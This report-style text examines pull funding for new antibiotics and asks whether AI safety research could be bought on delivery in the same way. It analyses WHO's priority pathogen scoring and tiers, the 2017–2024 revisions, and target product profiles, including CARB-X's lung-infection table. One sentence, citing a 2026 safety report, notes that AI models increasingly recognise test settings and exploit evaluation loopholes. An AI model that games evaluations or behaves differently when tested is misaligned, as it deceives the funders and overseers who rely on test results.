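# Target product profiles and priority pathogen lists as definitions of outputs worth paying for, and whether AI safety research can be defined the same way

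## Paying for results: what has to be defined first

Governments and charities that want a new medicine or technology can pay for it before or after it exists. Push funding pays for research in advance, for example through a grant to a laboratory. A pull mechanism is a promise to pay for a defined result once someone delivers it. If the research fails, the funder loses the money it gave as a grant, but owes nothing under a pull mechanism, where the researchers and their investors bear the loss.

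Anyone who promises to pay for results has to write down what counts as a result. For antibiotics, the World Health Organization (WHO) provides much of that definition in two kinds of document. Its priority pathogen list ranks drug-resistant bacteria by the need for new treatments and other measures, and its target product profiles set out the characteristics a desired product should have. WHO (2026) published three new profiles for antibacterial drugs in March. People have also begun to propose buying AI safety research on similar terms, for example in *Pulling on AI safety with money*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong.

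### How the promises work

Pull mechanisms take several forms. A prize is a lump sum for meeting a published target. The Ansari XPRIZE, for example, offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 km twice in two weeks. In an advance market commitment (AMC), donors promise to subsidise purchases of a future product that meets a set specification, as five governments and the Gates Foundation did for pneumococcal vaccines. AMR Insights' *Revitalizing the antibiotic pipeline by implementing new R&D pull incentives* defines a market entry reward as a one-off payment to a developer when a new drug is approved.

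The case for paying for results is that researchers often know their own costs and chances of success better than a grant committee can judge from their proposals, as *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) points out. A reward on delivery attracts teams that expect to succeed and gives them a reason to work hard once they have started. The drawback is that teams must finance years of work before any money arrives. Private firms pay more for capital than governments do, and a group with the best idea but no backers may never enter. A large reward can therefore raise the effort of each team and still lower the chance that anyone succeeds, because fewer teams try. For this reason, *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) treats payment for results as a supplement to grants, not a replacement.

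### Where buyers are missing

Such promises make the most sense when an invention is worth far more to the world than its inventor can charge. A 2026 essay from the Center for Global Development, a research institute, gives COVID-19 vaccines as an extreme case. The capacity to make three billion courses a year was worth an estimated $5,800 per course, but buyers paid between $6 and $40.

Good medical practice makes this problem worse for antibiotics. Doctors hold a new antibiotic in reserve to slow the spread of resistance. A course is usually short, whereas a patient may take a heart drug for decades. The new drug also has to compete on price with old generics that still cure many infections. Medical Brief reported that John-Arne Røttingen, chief executive of the health research charity Wellcome, called the result a market failure and said that an antibiotic brings in relatively little revenue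 over the life of its patent. According to CIDRAP's *Report highlights ‘spots of progress’ in a challenging landscape for new antibiotics*, a news story from the University of Minnesota, the number of candidates in large companies' pipelines has fallen from 92 to 60 since 2021. Smaller firms have taken up some of the work, though many of them struggle to survive. A subsidy on each dose would raise their income, but it would also reward them for selling more of a drug that doctors ought to use sparingly. The market entry reward avoids this by paying for the drug's arrival on the market, regardless of how much of it is sold.

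AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Alignment research is the part of it that tries to make a system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Businesses will pay for some of this work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies, which will pay for a safer model because they lose reputation if their chatbots give customers unqualified legal advice. In Tsoy's mathematical model, competition pushes such firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, while the company that supplies the underlying AI model may spend too little because it collects only part of the benefit. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, where the incentive is probably weaker still, since most of the people harmed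 would never have bought anything from the developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that firms probably undersupply exploratory safety research because it has high upfront costs and its benefits spill over to competitors. This is a standard argument about basic research, and it would hold even for a company that cared a good deal about safety.

### Three demands on a promise to pay

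The lack of a buyer is a reason for somebody to pay, but it does not show that payment on delivery will work. *The Case for More Pull Financing* (Dissanayake and Camps Adrogué, Center for Global Development, 2023) recommends prizes where "we know how to tell if a problem has been solved". That condition has three separate requirements, and a project can meet any two and fail the third.

The funder must be able to specify, before the work is done, what result will earn payment. Clancy and colleagues contrast a call for work on pandemic preparedness with a call for a vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus. The first wording is adequate for a grant, but if payment depended on it, the funder could reject whatever the developer delivered, and a court would have little basis for deciding whether the work qualified. Developers who foresee this invest less, which economists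 call the hold-up problem. A contest for the best entry requires somewhat less specification, since the organiser only needs a way to rank entries. But without a minimum threshold, the organiser must pay for the best entry even if all the entries are poor.

Plenty of valuable research meets the other conditions for paying by results but can't be specified in advance. A grant under the US National Science Foundation's Digital Libraries Initiative supported work on PageRank, the method of ranking web pages that became the foundation of Google. Nobody planning a programme on digital libraries could have described that result in a contract. Once PageRank existed, an outsider could compare its rankings with those of other search engines, and people wanted useful rankings.

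**Verification.** A third party must be able to decide whether the delivered result meets the specification. According to Kremer's *Creating Markets for New Vaccines* (2001), courts treat a publicly advertised contest as a binding contract, and they almost always uphold an independent judge's decision unless the judge acted in bad faith or exceeded the powers set out in the rules. Developers still worry about the judge, because once a firm has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a vaccine, the adjudicators may be tempted to demand endless further tests or to offer a price that covers manufacturing but none of the research. Kremer proposes, partly on the model of central banks, giving committee members long terms to limit political pressure and appointing some former industry staff, whose background would reassure developers.

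Judges with too much freedom can spoil a contest even when some of the criteria are objective. *Pulling on AI safety with money* describes an XPRIZE competition whose organisers added rules midway. Several entrants met the objective criteria, but the organisers awarded no grand prize because those entrants failed a subjective round of judging.

Even when a specification is clear, it may not be practical to check whether a product meets it. Suppose a funder offers to pay for a vaccine that protects for thirty years. Lasting protection is what the funder values, but a trial would need thirty years to confirm it, and few investors would wait that long. The funder would probably accept a substitute measure, such as a few years of follow-up or a level of antibodies in the blood, and hope that it predicts lasting protection.

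The proxy gap, which is the difference between what a specification measures and what the funder values, has to be small. Kremer's example of a gap is a malaria vaccine that gives temporary protection but interferes with the natural immunity that people in malarious regions acquire. A rule requiring malaria cases to fall by a given amount during a trial would be clear, and an independent statistician could verify the fall, but the vaccine might only postpone deaths.

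One way to narrow the gap is to add conditions. Kremer lists many candidates, including efficacy by strain and age group, the number of doses, side effects, and the length of protection. Another way is to make users spend some of their own money. Under Kremer's scheme, a vaccine would first have to meet technical requirements, and then a developing country would have to want it enough to contribute a co-payment and draw down a limited account. A vaccine that needs ten precisely timed doses might pass the technical stage and suit an army, but most health ministries would not buy it. Kremer and colleagues likewise value co-payments as protection against products that meet the specification but not users' needs. With a market entry reward, the developer gets the money whether or not anyone buys the drug, so the eligibility rule alone has to exclude such products.

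Unlike a vaccine, an AI system can behave differently when it is being tested. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A funder who pays for a good test score may therefore be paying for good behaviour that does not carry over to real use.

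### Two ways to get a payment wrong

A payment rule can lead a funder to pay for a worthless result or refuse a valuable one. Paying for the malaria vaccine that postpones deaths would be the first kind of error. To illustrate the second, Kremer imagines a rule that requires 90% efficacy against every strain of a disease, and a candidate vaccine that is 99% effective against most strains but 85% effective against the others. If those other strains caused a fifth of all cases, the vaccine would prevent about 96% of all cases (0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 85% = 96.2%). The funder would have to reject it, yet would pay in full for a vaccine that was 90% effective against every strain.

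Both errors do most of their harm before anyone submits a claim, because developers read the rules at the start and choose their projects accordingly. They lean toward the cheapest project that qualifies under a lax rule, and they drop promising work that might narrowly miss a strict one. Wrongful refusal is harder to notice afterwards, because a vaccine that a bad threshold discouraged never reaches a trial.

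Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both at once, the funder needs a better measurement or a payment that does not depend on a single cut-off. Kremer suggests a base price with bonuses for quality, and a grey zone in which a scientific committee may admit a useful product that falls short of the highest standard. But each adjustment gives the adjudicators more to decide, and developers who distrust them will place less value on the promise of payment. No threshold suits every field, because the harm from each error varies between fields. Paying for a harmless but useless product wastes the reward. In AI safety, a wrongful payment could do much more harm if a developer released a dangerous system because the funder had certified a safety method as working.

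### The question for AI safety

Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as their example of a problem whose solution a policymaker may be unable to describe. A policymaker may know that AI systems pose risks but not know what a verifiably safe system would look like or how to test for one. In their framework, this rules out advance market commitments and prizes for reaching a fixed target. The remaining options are research contracts, managed programmes and joint ventures if the funder can identify capable teams, and contests for the best entry if it cannot.

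Their example concerns a whole safe system, but most safety research delivers something smaller, such as a proof, a tool, a test or a training method. The question is which of these outputs a funder could specify and verify well enough to pay for on delivery, with a tolerable proxy gap. The report starts with medicine, because WHO and its partners have had to solve the same problem with real products. It covers how WHO ranks bacteria, how a profile describes a drug, how trials establish that the drug is good, and what happened when donors wrote a profile into the pneumococcal vaccine contract. It then covers the use of lists, scores and prize criteria as conditions for reward. The AI safety sections start with the outputs that look easiest to profile, then cover the prizes and bounties that organisers have already tried to judge, and finally alignment itself.

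## How WHO ranks drug-resistant bacteria

Until 2017, companies largely decided for themselves which bacteria to develop antibiotics against, and medical need, market size and investor pressure all influenced their choices. According to WHO's *Global priority list of antibiotic-resistant bacteria to guide research, discovery, and development*, its member states wanted a global ranking to steer research money towards the infections that most need new drugs. WHO (2024) updated the 2017 list, which now has 15 entries in three tiers: critical, high and medium.

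WHO ranks drug-resistant bacteria with a points system. *The WHO Bacterial Priority Pathogens List 2024* (Sati, Carrara and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists chose the candidates, rated them on eight criteria and decided how much each criterion should count.

### Choosing and rating the candidates

Each candidate is a bacterium paired with a type of antibiotic that it resists. The gut bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* appears twice, once for strains that resist third-generation cephalosporins, a widely used class of antibiotic, and once for strains that resist carbapenems, which doctors rely on when other drugs fail. WHO rates these strains separately because a patient with a carbapenem-resistant infection has fewer drugs left to try.

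WHO picked 23 advisers from 120 applicants. They started from the 2017 list, five national lists and a study of deaths from resistant infections worldwide, and reached agreement through discussion and a survey. They dropped five of the 2017 list's bacterium-drug pairs and added four, which left 24.

The team then rated the pairs on eight criteria. Four are quantitative: the share of infected patients who die, the number of cases per million people, the years people live with disability as a result, and the ten-year trend in resistance. Each has five levels with fixed boundaries. Mortality, for instance, is high if more than 30% of patients die and low if fewer than 5% do. The trend gets the top level if resistance is rising in at least three of WHO's six regions, and the bottom level if it is falling significantly in at least one region and rising in none.

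The remaining criteria need more judgement. Transmissibility combines the record of outbreaks with evidence that the bacterium passes between people and animals, food or the environment. Preventability depends on how well hygiene, preventive treatment and community measures such as vaccination work. For treatability, WHO awards two points for each class of antibiotic that guidelines recommend as a first choice, and subtracts one if more than 20% of the resistant strains also resist that class. It adds points for oral drugs, treatment outside hospital and options that suit children, and subtracts one for high cost. Five points or fewer means low treatability. The last criterion, the pipeline, has only three levels, based on how likely drugs in development are to meet patients' needs in the next five to seven years, with extra credit for drugs that meet WHO's innovation criteria.

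A bacterium scores higher if its infections are hard to treat, because the ranking is meant to show where new treatments are most needed. It also scores higher if those infections are hard to prevent and few drugs for them are in development. A deadly infection that several cheap drugs can cure may therefore rank below a less deadly one that doctors struggle to treat.

### How experts set the weights

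Ranking bacteria from their ratings also requires deciding whether, for example, a high death rate matters more than a lack of new drugs in development. To find out how specialists weigh these criteria, WHO invited 100 of them, including its own advisers, to take a survey in April and May 2023. It used the answers of 79.

In each question, experts compared two imaginary bacteria described by two criteria and chose which should have priority for new antibiotics, or called them equal, assuming everything else was the same. In one sample question, the first bacterium kills 11–20% of patients and new drugs for it are possible, while the second kills more than 30% but new drugs for it are likely. Half the experts answered 43 questions or more, and software used each expert's answers to calculate how much weight they gave each criterion.

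On average, treatability received 20% of the weight and mortality 15%. Preventability and the trend in resistance received 12% each, while incidence, non-fatal burden and transmissibility received 11% each. The pipeline received 8%.

A bacterium at the worst level of a criterion receives that criterion's full weight, and one at the best level receives 0%. The total score is the sum over all eight criteria, so it can range from 0% to 100%. The table shows the calculation for an invented hospital bacterium. It assumes the levels are evenly spaced, so the five levels score 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weight, and the three pipeline levels score 0%, 50% or 100%.

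| Criterion | Weight | Rating of the invented bacterium | Share of weight earned | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatability | 20 | Low | 100% | 20 |
| Mortality | 15 | Medium-high (21–30% of patients die) | 75% | 11.25 |
| Trend in resistance | 12 | Rising in two regions | 75% | 9 |
| Preventability | 12 | Medium-low | 75% | 9 |
| Incidence | 11 | Medium (1,001–5,000 cases per million) | 50% | 5.5 |
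| Non-fatal burden | 11 | Medium-low | 25% | 2.75 |
| Transmissibility | 11 | Medium | 50% | 5.5 |
| Pipeline | 8 | New drugs possible | 50% | 4 |
| Total | 100 | | | 67 |

If a company then released a drug that raised treatability from low to medium, the score would fall by 10 points to 57%, even before any drop in deaths.

Even spacing is a simplification, because the software estimates the value of each step from the experts' choices, and some steps are worth more than others. With evenly spaced levels, carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* would score about 78%, but its published score is 84%. The invented bacterium's 67% is therefore too rough to rank it on the real list.

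### From scores to tiers

The scores ranged from 84% for carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* to 28% for penicillin-resistant group B streptococci. WHO placed the top quarter of the 24 pairs in the critical tier, the middle half in the high tier and the bottom quarter in the medium tier.

Because WHO divides the ranked list into quarters, the critical group would still contain six pairs if new drugs halved every score or if every infection became harder to treat. The position of the cut is also a choice. *Discovery, research, and development of new antibiotics* (Tacconelli, Carrara and colleagues, 2018) divided the candidates for the 2017 list into thirds. With the 2024 scores, thirds would have made eight pairs critical, adding drug-resistant *Salmonella* Typhi, which causes typhoid, and *Shigella*, which causes severe diarrhoea. A funder who wanted "critical" to mean a fixed level of need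 would have to set a minimum score and keep the criteria the same from one edition to the next.

WHO then merged related bacteria that resist the same type of drug, and gave each merged entry the position of its highest-ranked member. *K. pneumoniae*, *Escherichia coli* and *Enterobacter* belong to the bacterial order Enterobacterales. Their carbapenem-resistant forms ranked first, fifth and twelfth, so the merged entry took first place.

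Merging pairs shortens the list, but it also moves some low-scoring bacteria into a higher tier. The critical entries cover twelve pairs, although only six scored in the top quarter. Cephalosporin-resistant *Morganella* came 23rd out of 24, yet it is in a critical entry because *E. coli* with the same resistance came second. Carbapenem-resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of hospital infections, came tenth but is only in the high tier. If a reward depended on the tier alone, a drug for *Morganella* would earn more than a drug for *Pseudomonas*.

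### How far the ranking can be trusted

Each expert's weights produce a slightly different ranking. Sati and colleagues measured the agreement between these rankings with two standard statistics, on which 1 means identical rankings, and both came to 0.9. Some of this agreement follows from the design, because all the rankings used the same ratings. A bacterium with bad ratings on most criteria will come near the top under almost any weights. The result is good evidence that the exact weights matter little, but it doesn't show whether the ratings are right.

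The weights are fairly rough. The survey repeated two questions to check whether experts would give the same answers again. Of the 79 experts, 50 (63%) were consistent on both, 18 on one and 11 on neither. Some inconsistency is natural because the questions are hard, and the ranking barely changed when Sati and colleagues left out the least consistent experts.

Only 15 respondents came from low-income or lower-middle-income countries, compared with 46 from high-income ones. Those 15 gave treatability 17% of the weight, about four points less than the whole group did, and incidence 14%, about three points more. The ranking again hardly changed, though 15 people are a small sample from the countries where resistant infections do most harm.

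The ratings may be a bigger problem for those countries. Methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA), one of the leading causes of resistant infections worldwide, scored only 59%, partly because WHO rates it as highly treatable. Sati and colleagues acknowledge that many patients cannot get the drugs. In a hospital without them, treatability would in effect be low, and rating it that way would raise MRSA's score by 20 points to 79%, well above the 71% for typhoid, the highest score in the high tier. However, a hospital that cannot get existing drugs probably could not get a new one either. WHO's rating is therefore a reasonable way to decide which bacteria need new drugs, but a poor guide to where people are dying because they cannot get treatment.

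WHO has not always kept these two purposes apart. Its summary of the first list said the list "was not developed to identify public health threats", but the press release, *WHO publishes list of bacteria for which new antibiotics are urgently needed* (2017), described it as a catalogue of the bacteria that pose the greatest threat to human health. WHO widened the 2024 edition to guide public health measures as well as research, and Sati and colleagues warn readers to take care when using it for anything but research.

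Missing data add further uncertainty. WHO found no recent systematic reviews of mortality for several infections that people catch outside hospital, including typhoid, *Shigella* and gonorrhoea, so it used figures from the 2017 exercise and a global study of 2019. It searched only for mortality reviews published in English. Surveillance is weakest in some of the regions where the burden is probably heaviest. The ratings for prevention also don't account for whether a country could afford the measures.

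Tuberculosis fits the method worst. In 2017, WHO's *Prioritization of pathogens to guide discovery, research and development of new antibiotics* treated it separately, arguing that the same criteria could not sensibly cover both tuberculosis and acute infections. Tuberculosis spreads through the air, lasts for months and requires several drugs at once. For the 2024 edition, WHO first assessed it separately again, but the advisers later asked for a score on the common scale. The team adapted some of the criteria, for example by halving the credit for each drug in development, since a new drug is only one part of a treatment. Tuberculosis resistant to rifampicin, one of the main drugs against it, came fourth. Not all the advisers supported the approach or the ratings. Its exact rank is less meaningful than those of the other pathogens, though few people would dispute that it deserves a high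 priority.

### What changed between 2017 and 2024

The most important changes for drug developers are these:

| Bacterium and the drug it resists | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, rifampicin | Separate priority, unranked | Critical |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, carbapenems | Critical | High |
| *Shigella*, fluoroquinolones | Medium | High |
| *Helicobacter pylori*, clarithromycin | High | Removed |
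| *Campylobacter*, fluoroquinolones | High | Removed |
| *Staphylococcus aureus*, vancomycin | High | Removed |
| *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, penicillin | Medium | Removed |
| *Providencia*, third-generation cephalosporins | Critical, in a merged entry | Removed |

The other three additions were streptococci, all in the medium tier. One was *S. pneumoniae* again, this time for resistance to macrolides, a different class of antibiotic.

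Merging can make the list ambiguous, as *Providencia* shows. WHO removed it from the candidates, but it belongs to the Enterobacterales, and cephalosporin-resistant Enterobacterales are still a critical entry. A company with a drug for *Providencia* could claim that it qualifies under the Enterobacterales entry, and a funder could reject that claim by citing the removal.

*Pseudomonas* moved down because of its ratings on two criteria, the trend in resistance and how easily it spreads. Resistance had fallen in at least one region and risen in none, which put *Pseudomonas* at the bottom level for trend, and it spreads somewhat less easily than top-ranked carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae*. The two have the same rating on the other six criteria, including mortality and treatability. The trend criterion measures the direction of resistance, so a bacterium can rate low on it while resistance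 is still common. *Worldwide threatening prevalence of carbapenem-resistant Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a 2025 analysis, found high resistance rates around the world. *Global epidemiology of carbapenem-resistant Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a 2026 review, cites an estimate that these infections cause more than 38,000 deaths a year. Sati and colleagues themselves write that the move does not make research on *Pseudomonas* less urgent. If they are right, a funder who cut the reward because of the lower tier would be making a mistake.

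The removals have drawn the sharpest criticism. In *Open letter*, Veltcheva, Moreno-Manjón and colleagues (2025) want *Campylobacter* and *H. pylori* back on the list. *Campylobacter* is one of the most common causes of foodborne diarrhoea, and in the United Kingdom the share of strains resistant to fluoroquinolones rose from 5% in 1998 to 45% in 2018. *H. pylori* infects more than half the world's population and can cause stomach cancer. Estimates of its resistance to clarithromycin range from 30% to 50% in South America, the Middle East and China. WHO explained the removals only by referring to evidence and expert consensus.

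The letter also suggests that WHO mistook scarce data for low need, because data are scarce where laboratories in poor countries struggle to grow these bacteria. This is plausible but hard to prove, and *Shigella* moved up the list even though WHO reused old data for it too. The complaint about transparency is stronger. The advisers removed the five pairs before the scoring began, so the carefully chosen weights played no part in that decision and there are no 2024 scores to check.

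Another objection is that the list gives too little attention to agriculture and the environment as sources of resistance (Mukhopadhyay, Peng and Tun, 2025, *The 2024 WHO bacterial priority pathogens list*). Spread through animals and food is part of the transmissibility criterion, but that whole criterion carries only 11% of the weight. This limited attention matters a good deal for policy on farm antibiotics, but much less for deciding which human infections need new drugs.

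### What a revision means for a ten-year project

Suppose a company began a ten-year project on clarithromycin-resistant *H. pylori* in 2017. WHO had just placed the pathogen in the high tier, and Tacconelli and colleagues were soon urging companies to include it in their long-term plans. WHO removed it from the list in 2024. Patients still needed treatment, but the company could no longer cite the list when raising money, and it could not easily turn a half-finished drug into one for typhoid.

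Rival companies create a similar risk. Treatability and the pipeline together carry 28% of the weight, so a bacterium's score falls as other firms develop drugs against it. This makes sense for the funder, because a second good drug is usually worth less than the first, but it means a developer's reward may shrink just as its product is ready.

A funder could protect developers by promising to use the edition of the list in force when a project starts, but it might then have to pay for a drug that is no longer much needed. If the funder uses the edition in force on delivery, developers bear the risk that WHO will remove their pathogen from the list, and they will want a larger reward or stay away. This is the hold-up problem again, except that it can arise even if the buyer acts in good faith, because WHO can change the terms without being a party to the deal. A compromise would be to guarantee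 eligibility for a fixed number of years after a pathogen is removed.

It would also help if WHO scored the first edition's candidates with the second edition's method and published the results, so that developers could see why a bacterium changed tier. Between the two editions, WHO went from ten criteria to eight, redefined several of them and moved the tier boundaries. A developer therefore cannot tell from the list alone whether patients' needs have changed or only the way WHO measures them.

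### What the list leaves undefined

Even with a perfect ranking, a funder would still have to write most of the specification. For example, the list has a single critical-priority entry for carbapenem-resistant Enterobacterales, although these bacteria resist carbapenems in different ways. Some make enzymes called metallo-β-lactamases, and doctors have very few drugs that work against these strains. They have better and cheaper options for some other kinds of resistance. A drug that works only against the easier strains would match the entry as well as one that works against the hardest, but it would add much less to what doctors can already do. Sati and colleagues list this lack of detail among the limitations of their work.

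A high rank also doesn't mean that a new antibiotic is the best answer. WHO considers vaccines important for typhoid and tuberculosis, but an impractical investment for the resistant hospital bacteria near the top of the list. For gonorrhoea and *Shigella*, it suggests that vaccine developers might do better to target the whole disease, including strains that existing drugs still cure. A funder choosing between vaccines would therefore need a different ranking from a funder choosing between antibiotics.

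The entry "*Acinetobacter baumannii*, carbapenem-resistant" specifies which bacterium a drug should attack, but not whether the drug should treat pneumonia or bloodstream infections, how safe it must be, or whether a patient should be able to take it at home. In 2017, WHO's panel asked for oral drugs and for versions suitable for children, but in separate recommendations that had no effect on the ranking. WHO went further for tuberculosis. By 2023, a year before the disease joined the ranking, it had published profiles of the treatment regimens it wanted.

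## How a target product profile describes a wanted drug

A target product profile is a table of the characteristics that a drug, vaccine or medical test should have. Pharmaceutical companies use these tables for planning. For example, a firm with a candidate antibiotic writes down what it hopes to claim for the finished product, such as the infection it treats, the dose and the side effects, and compares new results with that plan. According to Cocco, Ayaz-Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Target Product Profiles for medical tests*, companies can also use profiles as voluntary briefing documents in discussions with the US Food and Drug Administration.

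Public bodies use the same format to describe a product that doesn't exist yet, for any developer who might try to make it. Terry, Plasència and Reeder (2019), in *Analysis of the Health Product Profile Directory*, examined the 215 profiles in WHO's online directory and found that all of them were of this public kind, including the 16 written by companies, none of which referred to a particular candidate. Both uses share a name, so readers often can't tell a profile's purpose from its title. The purpose matters once money is involved, because a developer who misses a funder's target loses the reward, while a company that misses its own target can lower it and continue.

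### Rows and columns

A profile has a row for each characteristic and usually two columns. The minimum column gives the level a product must reach to be usable. The preferred column, sometimes called ideal or optimal, gives the hoped-for level.

A profile for an antibiotic usually has rows for the indication (the disease the drug treats), the organisms it must act on, the patients, efficacy, safety, route and dose, stability in storage, and cost. The practical rows are included because a drug can cure infections in a trial and still be of little use elsewhere. An intravenous drug is hard to give in a clinic with no beds, and a drug that needs refrigeration may spoil on the way there.

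WHO's *TPP* for oral treatment of cystitis, a bladder infection, has a clear row on shelf life. The drug must keep for at least one year, and preferably three, in a hot and humid climate, which laboratories simulate at 30 °C and 65% relative humidity. A laboratory could run most of that test without asking WHO to clarify it.

For products at an early stage of development, WHO may publish only preferred product characteristics. WHO's *Target Product Profiles, preferred product characteristics and target regimen profiles* explains that these documents state preferences but no minimum criteria. They can guide a grant programme, but a funder who wanted to pay on delivery would have to add a minimum standard.

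### How WHO drafts a profile

WHO first asks whether the disease is a priority and whether existing products, or ones in development, already meet the need. Lammie and Dagne (2024) describe the next steps in *WHO Target Product Profiles (TPP) Process and Implications for WHO NTDs*. WHO staff define the scope, obtain approval from WHO's science department and check that people outside WHO would use the document. They then form a drafting group of scientists, public health officials, regulators and representatives of users in the countries concerned.

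WHO posts the group's draft for 28 days of public consultation and particularly seeks comments from industry, funders, scientists and users. The group then reviews the comments and a proposed new version. It can call for another round or endorse the text as version 1.0, which WHO dates, publishes and adds to its directory.

A standing advisory group on antibacterial research drafted the profiles in WHO's *Target product profiles for new antibacterial agents* (2026), which includes annexes on the process and on the members' declarations of interest. The declarations let readers see who might gain from a particular wording, but they do not remove the conflict. The companies consulted have a similar conflict. They know better than most health officials what chemistry can achieve, yet each gains from a minimum that its own candidate already meets. They have little reason to lobby hard while a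 profile is only guidance, but would have much more if it decided who received a large reward.

The scope of a profile can change during drafting. *WHO draft TPPs for MDR bacterial infections* (Rex, 2025) listed the targets of the draft Gram-positive profile as vancomycin-resistant *Enterococcus faecium* and other Gram-positive bacteria, such as MRSA. The final 2026 profile focuses on vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and MRSA appears in the meningitis profile instead. An MRSA drug for bloodstream infections would have fit the draft better than the final version.

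### One profile, line by line

CARB-X, a partnership based at Boston University, gives grants for early work on antibacterial products. Its *Target Product Profile* of September 2024 has separate tables for lung, urinary and diarrhoeal infections. The table below condenses the one for Gram-negative lung infections. The last column, added here, shows how a third party could check each row.

| Row | Minimum | Ideal | How to check it |
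|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | Pneumonia acquired in hospital or on a ventilator, with any associated bloodstream infection | The same, preferably also pneumonia acquired elsewhere that needs hospital care | Clinical trial |
| Organisms | *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, including multidrug-resistant strains | Either *P. aeruginosa* or Enterobacterales, preferably with several others | Laboratory |
| Patients | Adults | Adults and children over one year old | Clinical trial |
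| Length of treatment | 10–14 days | 5–10 days | Clinical trial |
| Route | Intravenous | Oral and intravenous | Laboratory and clinical trial |
| Doses per day | Up to 3 | Up to 3 intravenous, then up to 2 oral | Clinical trial |
| Efficacy | Equal to standard care | Equal to standard care or better | Clinical trial |
| Safety margin | 3 times the effective dose | More than 5 times the effective dose | Laboratory |
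| Other safety | "Clean safety profile", manageable drug interactions | The same | Judgement |
| Stability | At least 3 months at 4 °C | At least 3 months at 4 °C and 25 °C | Laboratory |
| Cost | Equivalent to current treatment in high-income countries | Manufacturing cost compatible with launch in low- and middle-income countries | Judgement |

Even the stability row, which looks the easiest to verify, leaves room for disagreement. A laboratory stores the drug at 4 °C for three months and measures how much remains, but CARB-X does not say how much must remain, so two judges could disagree about whether the same result passes. Three months in a refrigerator is also much less than a hospital needs. CARB-X requires six months at 30 °C and 75% humidity for diarrhoea drugs, and a three-year shelf life for urinary ones. The short period suits a candidate in early development, for which longer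 records may not exist yet, but a funder who paid for a finished drug by this standard might get one that expires before a hospital can use it.

The safety margin is the gap between the dose that works and the dose that starts to do harm. Suppose a drug cures infected mice at 20 mg per kilogram of body weight, and rats show no ill effects at 60 mg. By dose, the margin is threefold and the drug passes. But if rats clear the drug from their blood faster than mice do, the higher dose might produce only twice the blood level that cured the mice, which supports only a twofold margin. CARB-X doesn't specify the species or how to make the comparison.

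Laboratories can also measure the lowest concentration of a drug that stops a strain of bacteria from growing. For the organisms row, they would still need to know how many strains to test, where to collect them and what concentration is low enough.

Testing efficacy requires a clinical trial. No trial can show that two drugs are exactly equal, so a developer would normally run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a stated margin. The row gives no margin and doesn't name the standard treatment, which varies between hospitals and changes over time. CARB-X is more precise in its urinary table, which uses the term "non-inferior" and gives examples of drugs for comparison. In the lung table, the ideal column adds nothing to the efficacy requirement, because a drug that only equals standard care satisfies both columns.

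Some wording leaves the decision to whoever is judging. Every antibiotic has side effects, and doctors will accept a risk of kidney damage in a patient who may die of resistant pneumonia but not in someone with a bladder infection. A judge would therefore need to know how much harm still counts as "clean". The cost row is also hard to apply. "Current treatment" in rich countries includes both cheap generics and expensive new drugs. The ideal column covers the cost of making the drug, not its price, so a company could make a drug cheaply and still charge more than poor countries can pay.

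The minimum and ideal columns also conflict. Any drug that meets the ideal requirement should meet the minimum as well, but one that kills *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and other Enterobacterales, and not *P. aeruginosa*, meets the ideal requirement for organisms and fails the minimum. The treatment row has the same fault if read literally, since a seven-day course is too short for the minimum column. A sensible judge would assume that a shorter course is better, but common sense doesn't settle which bacteria CARB-X would accept.

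The March 2024 version of CARB-X's *Target Product Profile* already contained the conflict over organisms. Its minimum was *P. aeruginosa* "+/-" Enterobacterales, and its ideal was one "and/or" the other. By September, CARB-X had replaced these phrases with a plain choice in the ideal column and added that a drug without activity against *P. aeruginosa* must cover *K. pneumoniae*, so the option looks deliberate.

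These gaps do little harm in a grant programme, because CARB-X can discuss them with applicants. It also has separate criteria for admitting a project, some of which are easier to apply. The March document requires, for example, that a compound is more than 90% pure, still works when chemists make it again and stops a relevant pathogen from growing in a standard laboratory test. Those are reasonable conditions for starting research, but meeting them is only weak evidence that patients will benefit.

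### WHO's antibacterial profiles of 2020 and 2026

WHO published its first four antibacterial profiles in 2020 to add more detailed guidance to its 2017 priority list, according to AMR Insights. They cover enteric fever (typhoid and similar infections), gonorrhoea, sepsis in newborns and urinary tract infections. Apart from sepsis, people mostly catch these infections outside hospital.

The three profiles of March 2026 follow the 2024 list and focus on severe disease. One covers bloodstream infections and hospital pneumonia caused by resistant Gram-negative bacteria. Another covers resistant Gram-positive infections in people who are critically ill or have weak immune systems. The third covers bacterial meningitis. WHO reports that meningitis of this kind kills about one in six people who get it and leaves one in five with a long-term disability.

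Target product profiles add some details that the priority list omits. For carbapenem-resistant *Acinetobacter baumannii*, WHO's Gram-negative profile names bloodstream infections and pneumonia, and it also covers resistant Enterobacterales and *P. aeruginosa*. CARB-X treats activity against *A. baumannii* as only a bonus. WHO's inclusion of *P. aeruginosa* also supports the view that new drugs for it did not become less urgent when it moved to a lower tier in 2024.

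The list and the profiles do not always match. WHO removed penicillin-resistant *Streptococcus pneumoniae* from the list in 2024, but the meningitis profile covers penicillin-resistant infections that people catch outside hospital, and this bacterium is a leading cause of them. A drug for these infections could match the profile but not the list. WHO also moved *Shigella* up to the high tier in 2024, but none of the seven profiles is for the diarrhoea it causes. A funder using both documents would have to say whether a drug must satisfy both or only one.

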